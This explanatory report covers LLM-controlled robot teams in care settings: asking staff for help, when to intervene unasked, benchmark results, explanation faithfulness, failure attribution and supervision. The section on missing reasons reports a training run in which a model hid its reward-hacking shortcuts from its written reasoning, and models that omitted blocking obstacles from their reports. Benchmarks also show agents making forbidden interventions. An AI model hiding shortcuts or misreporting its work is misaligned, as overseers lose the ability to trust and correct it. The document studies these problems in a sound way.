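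Letting a person take the controls doesn't guarantee success either. Even with full control, people collected fewer than half of the pieces, and some found the arm hard to operate. In the help-on-request condition, some people typed instructions instead of taking over, and others made the two robots collide. A porter who has never driven the delivery robot may do better to walk over and pick up the cup by hand.

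Human control can also be partial. In slides from August, Johns Hopkins APL (2026) proposes letting medics switch between driving a robot, sharing control with it and giving it high-level tasks, while keeping their authority over it.

### Telling the planner what the rescuer did

After a person completes a step that a robot couldn't, the scheduling agent's record is out of date. Suppose the kitchen robot can't lift Mrs Hale's cup, so a porter takes control and puts it on the tray. If nobody tells the scheduling agent, its record still has the cup on the counter. The agent may then send the robot to look for the cup there, fail again and ask for help again, or it may even order a second tea.

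Hasegawa and colleagues have the operator describe the result in ordinary language, for example that the remotely controlled robot grasped the towel and put it on top of the other robot. The model uses this report to reassess the situation and plan the next step.

A report of "done" is not enough, because the rescuer may not have done exactly what the robot asked. For example, the porter might have spilled the tea and poured another cup from the carton of sweetened tea. The scheduling agent needs a report of where the cup is, what is in it and what the robots are holding. A camera can confirm some of this before the work continues.

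The case for reporting back rests more on this reasoning than on the experiment. No participants rescued the robot without reporting the result, so the study doesn't show how much of the value came from the report and how much from the rescue.

### When people decline to help

A recovery plan whose last step is asking a person for help fails if that person refuses. Four of the 18 MICoBot trials failed, and in two of them the user had refused to help. One user rejected the robot's requests twice in a row, which ended the trial. The other wanted the robot to do something it couldn't, and refused to help when it explained this. Other causes included the robot not letting go of a drill and a gift bow falling to the floor. Yu and colleagues conclude that MICoBot fails mainly because it can't get people to help, but four failures are too few to establish a main cause.

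The plain GPT-4o planner failed far more often than MICoBot but averaged only 0.9 requests for help per trial, compared with MICoBot's 2.9. People have few chances to refuse a system that seldom asks for help, so a ward shouldn't treat a low number of refusals as a sign of success.

Refusals can also be temporary. In one session, MICoBot's estimate of the user's willingness fell to 5% after two refusals, then rose to 80% when the user accepted its next two requests.

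MICoBot had only one person to ask, but a ward has several. If each member of staff independently agreed to 55% of requests, as MICoBot's users did before any negotiation, the robot would find a helper about 80% of the time by asking two people and about 91% by asking three. It wouldn't need to press anyone to change their mind. The real figures would be lower because staff may all be busy at once. If nobody can come, the robot should park out of the way and tell the nurse that Mrs Hale's tea hasn't arrived.

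## Deciding when to act unasked in homes and hospitals

Suppose the delivery robot reaches room 12 with the tea and Mrs Hale doesn't answer. She is probably asleep, but she has diabetes, and her blood sugar may be so low that she can't call for help. The nurse asked only for tea, so the robot has no instruction that covers this.

When a team is unsure about an errand, it can usually wait or ask. In care, the person who needs help may be unable to ask for it, and a delay may harm them, but they may also not want help. By default, a HUDDLE team holds back if any robot still objects. This caution suits a patient waiting for a scanner, but holding back is riskier than acting when someone has collapsed.

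### The intervention threshold

Whether to act depends on how likely it is that Mrs Hale needs help and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that she needs help, C_wrong the cost of interrupting her needlessly and C_missed the cost of leaving her when she needs help. Acting is a mistake only if she is fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Leaving her has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is therefore better when

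p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A robot that estimates a 3% chance of an emergency should wake her, even though 97 out of 100 such interruptions would be needless. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out two thresholds, because a doctor who is unsure whether to treat can first order a test. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies decision theory to software that offers help unasked, using a meeting scheduler as its example.

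A robot can also test before it acts, by looking at Mrs Hale or asking if she is all right. Suppose this always reveals the truth. The test carries a penalty of 0.2 because it disturbs her slightly, and a further 2 in a real emergency because of the delay.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 50p |
| Check first | 0.2 + 2p |
| Call for help at once | 1 − p |

The robot should leave her alone if p is below about 0.4% and call the emergency team at once if p is above about 27%. In between, it should check first, so a 3% chance is now enough reason to speak to her but not to call the team. If the loss from the delay were 10 instead of 2, the robot should call at once if p is above about 7%.

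### What the formula leaves out

An interruption can be embarrassing or patronizing as well as annoying. A robot that comes in while a nurse is washing Mrs Hale embarrasses her, even if it explains why it came. One that checks on her every ten minutes treats her as less capable than she is. If she has said she doesn't want the robot in her room at night, raising C_wrong represents her wish poorly, because a large enough C_missed will always outweigh it. The ward should treat her refusal as a rule, with any exceptions agreed with her in advance.

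The harm from each kind of mistake also differs between people. For a light sleeper, the harm of a needless waking might be rated 5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold for acting from 2% to 9%. For a patient on blood thinners, the harm of a missed fall might be rated 200, which lowers the threshold from 2% to 0.5%. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tests ways for people with severe motor impairments to tell a robot how often to notify them, how fast to move and how close to come. Ward staff could ask patients similar questions on admission.

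The formula also treats each decision separately, although people get used to alarms. If every alert were only just above the 2% threshold, about 49 in 50 would be needless, and nurses might start to ignore them. Let r be the share of real emergencies in which an alert actually brings help in time. The threshold becomes

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + r × C_missed)

If nurses respond in time to only half the real alerts, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.8%. Each needless alert can therefore make later ones less useful.

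### One smoke alarm, four causes

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested such decisions in simulated homes. One agent controlled one robot and the home's connected devices, so the study did not test a team of agents. Most runs took place in a house with ten indoor rooms, where the agent could use up to eight cameras. The devices included smoke, leak and door sensors, and a watch that detects falls. The robot had wheels, a humanoid upper body and two hands.

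The 20 tasks cover household hazards, residents' requests, visitors at the door, falls and routine chores. Several tasks start with the same alert but need different responses. A smoke alarm may mean that a pan is overheating, a pan is on fire, a resident is cooking or the sensor is faulty. The agent must switch off the stove and call emergency services if there is a fire, but do neither if a resident is cooking.

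Six models attempted every task twice, and 122 of the 240 runs failed. The table shows how many failed runs included a forbidden intervention or lacked a required one. The last column applies the 50-to-1 ratio from the earlier example.

| Model | Failed runs (of 40) | Forbidden intervention | Missed intervention | Cost at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 8 | 2 | 108 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 156 |
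| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 0 | 8 | 400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 12 | 2 | 112 |

Forbidden interventions outnumbered missed ones 42 to 16. Gemma instead erred mainly by failing to act. Across all its tests in the main house, Gemma called emergency services in just one of the 20 cases that required it, and it left the water running in every real leak.

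HomeLoop scores missed and forbidden interventions equally, since either one fails the run, and ElMallah and colleagues list this among its limitations. Weighting them differently can change the ranking substantially. Gemma came fourth in the overall scores and Luna fifth, but if a missed intervention counts as 50 times as bad as a forbidden one, Luna has the lowest weighted error total of the six models and Gemma the highest. Gemma's total is the highest at any ratio above 2 to 1. This is a rough calculation, because the counts are small and the harm from a forbidden intervention ranges from a spoiled dinner to a needless emergency call.

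The balance of errors also depends on the mix of tasks. Each model faced six real smoke or leak alarms and eight benign or faulty ones. Together, the models switched off the stove or the water in 34 of 36 real cases and 34 of 48 benign or faulty ones. If 95 of every 100 alarms in a home were benign or faulty, models with these rates would act needlessly about 67 times and correctly about five times.

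### Looking before acting

Astra, Gemini and Luna usually switched off the stove or water within a second of the alarm, and 39 of their 40 commands came before they had taken a picture. The other three models always took a picture first, which typically delayed them by 17 to 25 seconds. A heating pan did not catch fire until 170 seconds after the alarm, so the models had time to take a picture first.

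The simulation paused while the models were thinking. With that time added back, most of them would still have been well ahead of the fire, but a leak allowed less time. Water escaped at 40 litres a minute and the limit was 60 litres, so an agent had 90 seconds. When the researchers replayed the runs with the thinking time included, one Qwen run exceeded the 60-litre limit.

Acting first can be acceptable. Astra switched off the stove while a resident was cooking and identified the cook about 15 seconds later. If a robot then turned the stove back on and apologised, many people would accept the interruption in exchange for protection from fire. HomeLoop's rules require the stove to stay on throughout, so they don't allow for this. A needless call to emergency services is much harder to undo than switching off a stove.

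Looking before acting doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Sonnet and Qwen took pictures but still switched something off in five and six, respectively, of the eight benign or faulty cases. Pictures clearly helped, though. When Astra and Gemma received only a list of detected objects and people's postures, each passed three fewer of the 20 tasks, and Astra called emergency services for a resident asleep in bed. A ward that keeps cameras out of bedrooms to protect dignity should therefore expect more needless alerts, or have the robot knock and ask.

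Showing the models what each action cost didn't improve their decisions. Astra passed 10 tasks instead of 12, and Gemma passed 10 instead of 11. Astra left the laundry in the dryer and told the resident, calling this "the best inexpensive option". The listed costs left out the harm of not acting, so this wasn't a test of the threshold formula. Each model made only one run under these conditions.

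Models that overreact to alarms can still miss less obvious needs. None of them locked the house after the resident left, and only Astra emptied the dryer.

Gemma's restraint also varied between homes. In ten other simulated homes, it made forbidden interventions in 15 runs, and it interrupted a resident's cooking in seven of the eight homes that included that task. Its success rate was 42%, compared with 60% on the same mix of tasks in the main house. A hospital that tests an agent on one ward could therefore misjudge how often it will err on another, and whether it will intervene too much or too little.

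### Hospital chores in a chain

Deciding to help is useful only if the robot can do the job. Also in November, *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single agent could do simulated hospital chores by controlling a robot with a wheeled base and one arm. Each of the ten chores has five steps, every step depends on the result of the one before, and a run ends at the first failed step.

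So far, the researchers have completed 15 of 60 planned runs, with three models and three of the chores. All 15 runs passed the first step, for which the models had detailed instructions. Eight passed the second, four the third and two the remaining two. The other 13 runs ended for several reasons:

- **Counting instruments:** A card in the first picture showed which of two forceps the surgeon was keeping. The software then removed old pictures from the model's input, so a model had to write the fact down to keep it. Of six runs, two took the wrong forceps and one took neither. Four of the five forceps that models picked were the curved ones, so some right choices may have been luck.
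- **Moving a drip stand:** All three runs left it 52 to 89 cm from its mark, when the limit was 10 cm. Two models pushed it once and spent nearly all their remaining commands looking around. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed 17 times, and every push failed.
- **Admission paperwork:** None of the six runs finished, and four of them ended at the third step. Drawers were a common obstacle, with 60 of 62 attempts to open one failing across all the runs.

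The models usually tried something else after a failed command, but they found a working command and completed the step after only 50 of 189 failures. There were too few runs to rank the models or estimate how often they would succeed.

None of the benchmark's chores involves a patient. Jena and colleagues warn that even a high score would not be evidence that a robot is safe near staff or patients, and that hospital use needs clinical validation and regulatory review. A step fails if the robot closes in on someone within 30 cm, but the first results don't include a count of these events.

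A robot's clumsiness also raises the threshold for intervening, because r falls when the robot's attempt to help fails. If it succeeds one time in five, the threshold in the 50-to-1 example rises from 2% to 9%, even before counting any harm it does while trying. The robot should therefore fetch a nurse for Mrs Hale.

### Assistive systems with several agents

Several recent designs divide care work between agents, but their tests say little about when to step in. Gao and Zhong (2025), in *MARS*, describe four agents for a home robot that helps people with disabilities. One describes the scene, one ranks the risks, one plans and one criticises the plan. The second agent scores each risk by its severity and its distance from the person:

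risk = 0.6 × severity + 0.4 × e^(−0.5 × distance in metres)

A chair that fully blocks a wheelchair's path has a severity of 0.9. It scores 0.78 (high) at 1 metre and 0.59 (medium) at 4 metres. The score has no term for the chance that the person put the chair there on purpose and wants it left alone.

The tests used still images. GPT-5 and two human experts ranked the written output, and the full system ranked higher than versions with one or two agents removed. This is some evidence that each agent improves the advice, but the tests didn't include robots carrying out the advice or disabled people receiving it.

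*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) describes a companion robot with one agent for conversation and another that watches for falls and can override everything else. In a simulated facility, the robot responded correctly in 84 of 90 spoken trials, compared with 44 for a keyword system. It also acted on indirect requests. In nine of ten trials it fetched a drink when someone said "I'm thirsty", and in nine of ten it alerted a nurse when someone said "I feel dizzy". But the test included no similar remarks that called for leaving the person alone, so it couldn't show whether the robot overreacted. The ten people who rated the robot were aged 20 to 30.

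The study gives no error rate for detecting falls, which is the number a care home would need most. If the agent checked one picture a minute and wrongly reported a fall in one of every 2,000, it would raise about 263 false alerts a year for each resident. If a resident fell twice a year and the agent caught both falls, under 1% of its alerts would be for actual falls. In the earlier example, that probability is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to justify an emergency call.

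*To Help or Not to Help* (Tanneberg, Ocker and colleagues, 2024), an older study, did test restraint, though with a single GPT-4 agent. It simulated a robot at a table with two people. When one asked the other for an object, the robot should pass it only if the person asked couldn't see it, couldn't reach it or was busy. The study ran 1,500 tests with each of three prompts. With detailed rules, the robot was at least partly right in well over 90% of cases. Without them, that share fell below 90% when the robot should have stayed out of the way, but remained above 90% when it needed to help.

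Other multi-agent designs only talk with people, including two robots reviewed in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026). One tells stories, using separate agents for dialogue, prompts and emotions. Therapists rated how natural its dialogue was and how well it adapted to people's cognitive abilities. The other is a monitoring robot whose four agents separate casual conversation from memory assessment. It estimated dementia screening scores from everyday conversation.

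### Field studies with residents, patients and carers

Field studies of language-model robots in care are few, small and mostly short. One of the more detailed, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025), analysed single sessions with 28 people at a Paris day hospital for older patients over eight months in 2023. The robot gave a relevant answer in 25% of exchanges with its original software and in 74.5% after the team added a language model.

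Different people took part before and after the change, and the team improved other software at the same time, so the language model may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers recruited 41 people but left out those who refused to engage or whose session broke down, which may have inflated both figures. The robot stood in a quiet room and answered questions, so it never had to decide whether someone needed help.

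Longer studies also concern conversation. Qiu and colleagues describe five weeks of robot-led cognitive exercises for older adults and four weeks of well-being coaching for healthy employees. In another deployment, 47% of what people said led to a fallback reply because the software wasn't confident that it had understood. Qiu and colleagues value that figure because few studies report how often a robot fails or calls for a person, or when a carer should step in.

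People's accounts suggest which harms to count when an agent interrupts someone needlessly. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, researchers interviewed 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that uses a language model. The interviewees liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, privacy and losing human contact. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a voice assistant in the flats of older people in assisted living, but that study has only just begun and doesn't involve a robot.

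Talking robots in general have had larger and longer trials. *A randomized pilot study evaluating socially assistive robot effects on patient engagement* (Mlakar, Smrke and colleagues, 2025) recruited 229 surgical patients in Slovenia and gave about half of them access to a robot with scripted dialogues. The robot made no significant difference to how engaged patients were or how they rated their care. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90. Four wanted to keep the robot, although psychological tests showed no consistent improvement.

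Robots that do physical work in care settings have rarely used language models. Moxi, a delivery robot, already works in hospitals, but in July 2025 nurses couldn't give it instructions in ordinary language, according to *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025). *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few robots that handle objects have been used repeatedly in people's homes.

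A ward that wants to set an intervention threshold will therefore have to collect much of the evidence itself. It could start by running the agent silently alongside normal care, logging each moment when it would have stepped in, and having nurses compare the log with what happened. Needless alerts would soon show up, but the rate of missed emergencies would take much longer to measure because emergencies are rare. Even if the agent caught all of the first 30, it might still miss nearly one in ten in the long run.

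## Explaining the team's behaviour and tracing its faults

Different people need different explanations of the team's behaviour, and the team needs different records to give each one. When the delivery robot stops in the corridor outside room 12, a visitor coming the other way wants to know which side it will pass on. A nurse at the nurses' station wants to know why the team has put Mrs Hale's tea ahead of another patient's soup. The next morning, a safety officer wants to know how Mrs Hale came to drink sweetened tea.

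| Person | Question | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | What will the robot do next? | The next step of the plan and the intended path |
| Operator | Why did the team choose this? | The plan, the agents' messages and their written reasoning |
| Investigator | What went wrong, and where? | All of these, plus each agent's inputs, the sensor logs and, where available, model internals |

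Written reasoning is the text many models produce before answering. Internals are the numbers a model computes while producing its output.

The visitor can check the robot's explanation within seconds by seeing whether it passes on the side it signalled. This explanation doesn't need to include a reason, and an arrow projected on the floor would work better than a sentence. The explanation given to the nurse is harder to check. An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives affected the decision. Suppose the scheduling agent says it put Mrs Hale first because she had waited longest. If it would still have put her first with the two waiting times swapped, the explanation isn't faithful, even if it sounds sensible.

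### Robots that explain why they spoke

*Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Nigro and Cross, June 2026) collected hundreds of such explanations in a laboratory study. One language model controlled two robots in conversations with 24 groups of students, 66 people in all. Each group had to agree who would get which room in a shared flat and what each person would pay, with a total budget of 2,000 Swiss francs. At each turn, the model decided whether a robot should speak, which one, what it should say and to whom. It also wrote a short explanation of its decision.

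The model chose to speak in 467 of 610 decisions. A third of the explanations were about moving the group towards agreement. Another 27% were about balancing participation, for example by letting someone finish a thought, and 25% were about the aims of the negotiation, such as a fair split of the rent. Most of the rest were about keeping the conversation going.

In some groups both robots encouraged agreement, and in others one of them challenged people's proposals. The overall mix of explanations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group. But in the groups with a challenger, the explanations differed between the two robots. The negotiation's aims were the stated reason for 58 of the challenger's 83 interventions and only 29 of the other robot's 158.

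The explanations fitted the robots' roles, but this is weak evidence that they were faithful. The model's instructions described each role, so it could have written a suitable reason whatever had driven its choice. Spitale and colleagues avoid the word "reasoning" because they don't claim to know how the model decided. They also didn't test whether people understood the explanations or whether the interventions helped a group agree.

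A stricter test would change only the circumstance given as the reason. In 91 cases, the model's explanation was about waiting for people to finish their thoughts. Researchers could replay each of those moments with the thought complete. If the robot still stayed silent, its silence probably had another cause.

### Reasons that go missing

A model's written reasoning often reveals more than the explanation it gives a user. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading this reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that changes in training could make it less effective.

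Google came across an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

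Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was behaving better. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, silent ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause. The penalised run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

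Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so written reasoning is still worth reading, but innocent-looking reasoning isn't enough to rule out misbehaviour. A well-meaning ward could repeat Google's accident. If nurses give lower marks to every explanation in which the kitchen robot admits to skipping a label check, and the supplier trains the next version on those marks, the new version may check more labels, or it may just stop mentioning the ones it skips.

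Agents can also leave things out when they report finished work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions in a section on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

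For example, the scheduling agent might fail to open the admissions list, fall back on the kitchen's delivery log and report only that it has ordered the tea. Neither the nurse nor the kitchen robot would have any sign that the order might be wrong. Instructing agents to report what they couldn't do should help, as it did in Codex. A better safeguard is for ordinary software to log every failed search and command, because that record doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The Google and OpenAI findings both come from single models, so we still don't know how often omissions pass through a whole team.

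### What the agents' messages can settle

Messages between agents have an advantage over written reasoning, because the next agent acts on them. If the scheduling agent's order to the kitchen contains only "black tea", the missing words "no sugar" are part of the reason the kitchen robot used the sweetened carton. Staff can also read messages without special tools and find the point where a fact disappeared. HUDDLE did this by tracing each necessary fact through its robots' discussions.

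But a message shows little about what its sender knew. The scheduling agent may have read "no sugar" and left it out of its message, or a software fault may have removed the care notes from its input. Both produce the same message but need different repairs.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a complete record helps in tracing a failure. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains the records of 220 failed runs by three agent systems that browse the web, answer questions or repair software. The researchers gave a language-model investigator different parts of each record and asked which agent and which step had caused the failure. With complete records, it named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, which include their messages, it named the right agent about 54% of the time and the right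 step about 17% of the time.

The team's software should therefore save everything each agent received as well as everything it sent. For the kitchen robot, that means its instructions, the messages in its input, the camera image and the list of skills it could use. This log would contain Mrs Hale's care notes, so only investigators should be able to open it, and the visitor in the corridor should see only the arrow.

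### Finding the decisive error

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a team to fail. It differs from sorting failures into kinds, as Cemri and colleagues did, because its result is a particular moment in a particular run. In outline, it works like this:

1. State what the team should have achieved, such as black tea without sugar for Mrs Hale.
2. Collect the full record of the run and pick out the steps that could have caused the failure.
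3. Return the team to the moment before one of these steps, correct the step and let the team carry on.
4. Run the same stretch again without the correction.
5. Compare the outcomes, then repeat the test for the other suspicious steps.

The fourth point matters because language models don't always act in the same way. If the team would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, one good result after a correction proves little. The useful quantity is

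effect of a step = P(success with the step corrected) − P(success with the step unchanged)

If 18 of 20 corrected runs succeed and 3 of 20 unchanged runs do, the estimated effect of the correction is 75 percentage points (90% − 15%).

Several steps may have large effects, so investigators also need a rule for choosing the decisive error. Consider this record of the sweetened tea:

| Step | Agent | What happened |
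|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduling agent | Found "no sugar" in the care notes |
| 2 | Scheduling agent | Ordered "black tea" and left out "no sugar" |
| 3 | Kitchen robot | Poured from the sweetened carton |
| 4 | Verifier | Approved the cup without comparing it with the care notes, which was its job |
| 5 | Delivery robot | Took the cup to room 12 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. Taken literally, that points to step 2, because a complete order would have led the kitchen robot to look for unsweetened tea. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

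t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t fails

TraceElephant would place the decisive error at step 4, because until then the verifier could still have stopped the cup. Both answers are useful, because the team lost the fact at step 2 and its safety check failed at step 4. A hospital that fixed only one of these faults would remain exposed to the other.

When no single correction is enough, Wang and colleagues choose the one that would reduce the failure most. In one case, a team had to find the missing character in a line of code. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the lead agent passed them on unchecked at step 9, and a third agent made up an answer from them at step 12. The researchers' method attributed the failure to step 12, because correcting either earlier step would have eased the problem without solving it.

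*TraceElephant* and *DCFA* both test corrections less thoroughly than the outline suggests. In *TraceElephant*, the investigator proposes up to three candidate errors, and the software reruns the team from each one with an input altered to steer the agent away from the mistake. It checks only the next three steps, because unrelated variation builds up after that. *DCFA* uses a language model to predict how each correction would have changed the outcome, without rerunning the team, and the prediction can be wrong.

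Robots make replay harder. The ward can give the kitchen robot's agent the same camera image and order again and see whether it still picks the green carton. But the ward can't recreate the moment when a cup slipped, or how Mrs Hale reacted to the tea. Investigators would need a simulator or a careful re-enactment for those, and neither would match the original exactly.

### How often attribution finds the right step

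Most of this work builds on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It contains agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from the record in at least 21% of its cases. The table includes Chen and colleagues' summary of the early results.

| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
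|---|---|---|
| Who&When, early results | 51–54% | 12.5–13.5% |
| Who&When, DCFA on short records | – | 44.8% |
| Who&When, DCFA on long records | – | 20.7% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In a record with 25 steps, a random guess would find the right step 4% of the time, so these methods extract real information. But even the best TraceElephant result is wrong about the step two times in three. The main TraceElephant figures come from GPT-4o, and current models may well do better.

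The investigator in these TraceElephant tests also knew the correct answer to the task, or whether the repaired software had passed its tests. Without that knowledge, accuracy on full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step. A ward would often have this knowledge after a complaint, since someone can look up what Mrs Hale should have had, but not for mistakes that nobody has noticed.

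The DCFA results show that faults are harder to trace in long records, which average about 52 steps, than in short ones, which average about nine. Early mistakes are also hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a lead agent and fixed specialists, attribution found the right step in 8% of failures that began early, 19% of those that began midway and 52% of those that began late. Most of the system's failures began early. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until many steps later.

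More computation improves accuracy modestly. Replay added three percentage points to step accuracy on TraceElephant. On Who&When, the full DCFA method took about 300 seconds per case and was right 32.7% of the time across short and long records. A version without the simulated corrections took 32 seconds and was right 30.1% of the time. Five minutes is a short wait when investigating a serious incident, but the quicker version would do for routine failures.

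At these accuracies, a safety officer can use attribution to decide which steps to read first, but it isn't reliable enough for the officer to choose which agent to retrain unless someone has read the record. None of the benchmarks includes robots, whose failures may also have physical causes, such as a dirty lens or a slippery cup.

### Why experts disagree about blame

These scores assume that each failure has one right answer, but experts don't always agree on what it is. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently examine 289 records of agent teams' work. The specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. A long record took each of them about half an hour.

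All three specialists blamed the same step in only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them blamed. Two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed the other 56.1%. Much of this disagreement came from different ideas of how the team should have worked. If one specialist thinks an agent should have searched the web first and another thinks writing code was a reasonable start, they will blame different steps for the same failure. In the sweetened tea example, one may think the kitchen robot should read every label, while another may think it only has to follow its order.

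The specialists had no definition of a decisive error and could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement comes from how the task was set up. Some steps that only one of them marked may be real faults that didn't affect the outcome. But annotators can disagree even when they have a definition. Chen and colleagues' three annotators had one, and their independent first answers scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases through discussion.

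MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, keeps the disagreement among specialists and ranks steps by how many of them blamed each one. It therefore scores models from 0 to 1 on how closely their own rankings match, with the most weight on the steps at the top, rather than giving a single accuracy figure. On the long records, which came from a hand-designed team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the short records, which came from automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking.

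In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That is partly right, because a benchmark that accepts only one answer penalises a model for choosing a step that a competent expert would also blame. But the new scores measure agreement with experts, who can all make the same mistake, and a score of 0.44 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Different models also complement each other in tracing faults. On the long records, combinations of three models, each run once, scored between 0.48 and 0.50, higher than the 0.44 for the best single model run three times. A hospital could use such a combination to make a shortlist of suspect steps, then have staff examine those that several models flagged.

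The ward could also prevent some arguments about which agent was at fault by writing down each agent's duties before anything goes wrong. If it has made the verifier responsible for comparing every drink with the care notes, everyone can agree that the verifier failed at step 4. The best repair may still be to change something other than the verifier. Keeping sweetened tea out of the ward kitchen would have protected Mrs Hale whichever agent was to blame.

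### Looking inside the models

All these methods rely on what agents received, wrote or did. Interpretability research instead examines a model's internals to find what produced an output. Researchers often look for a pattern of internal numbers that appears when the model processes a particular idea, such as "sweetened". They then strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the output changes. The logic is the same as in replaying a step, but the change is made inside the model.

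For a robot, this could answer questions that can't be answered from the logs. Suppose the camera image shows the word "sweetened" on a carton, but the kitchen robot's written reasoning doesn't mention it. The model may have failed to read the word, or read it and given it no weight. If the pattern for "sweetened" is absent, better images or training in reading labels might help. If the pattern is present but changing it doesn't affect the robot's choice, the fault is in how the model uses the information. This approach could also test whether a movement model slowed down because of a person or a shadow on the floor.

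Examining a model's internals would explain much less about a team than about a single model. In the tea example, the kitchen robot never received the words "no sugar", so examining its internals could not reveal why they were missing. Investigators would have to trace the messages back to the scheduling agent before that model's internals were worth examining. They would also need access to those internals, which a hospital that rents the model over the internet doesn't have. The hospital can save the agents' inputs and messages itself, so it should start with those records and ask the supplier to examine a model only when they have narrowed the fault to one agent's decision.

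## Supervising and correcting a running team

A safety officer can investigate the sweetened tea the next morning, but a nurse who sees the kitchen robot reach for the green carton can still prevent the mistake. The nurse has five main ways to steer a running team, which differ in what she has to know and how long she has to act.

| Way of steering | What the person must know | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
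| Approve each plan | What should happen, and which facts the plan leaves out | As long as the patient can wait |
| Watch and step in | Where each robot is and what it will do next | Often seconds |
| Answer the team's requests | The answer, and enough of the situation to trust the question | Minutes, if the robot can wait safely |
| Edit the plan | Which other steps depend on the one she changes | Minutes, before the robots reach that step |
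| Stop everything | Only that something is wrong | A second or two |

Approval gives the nurse time to think, but "pour black tea" looks right unless she knows which carton the robot will use. By watching, she could see the carton, but only if she looks at the right moment. She might then correct the order or take control of the robot remotely. Answering requests takes the least attention, but she can't catch a mistake the team makes confidently this way, because the team won't ask her about it.

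Pressing a stop button takes almost no knowledge, so everyone on the ward should be able to do it. But a robot that stops in a lift doorway can block a bed, and stopping the whole team delays other patients' medicine, so the nurse also needs a way to pause a single robot. Before the team restarts, someone has to check what each robot is holding.

Zou and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the timing of feedback. Instructions before the work starts can prevent serious errors but take effort. Corrections during the work depend on timely alerts. Comments afterwards don't interrupt anyone but can't change the finished work.

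### How many robots one person can handle

The usual estimate is called fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich base it on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot stays acceptably effective after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

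Suppose a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the nurse's attention. While it works, she can attend to six other robots for 2 minutes each, then return to it. The fan-out is 12/2 + 1 = 7.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets a person ignore it for longer, but the robot also gets less done. They add that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the person has more to remember about each one.

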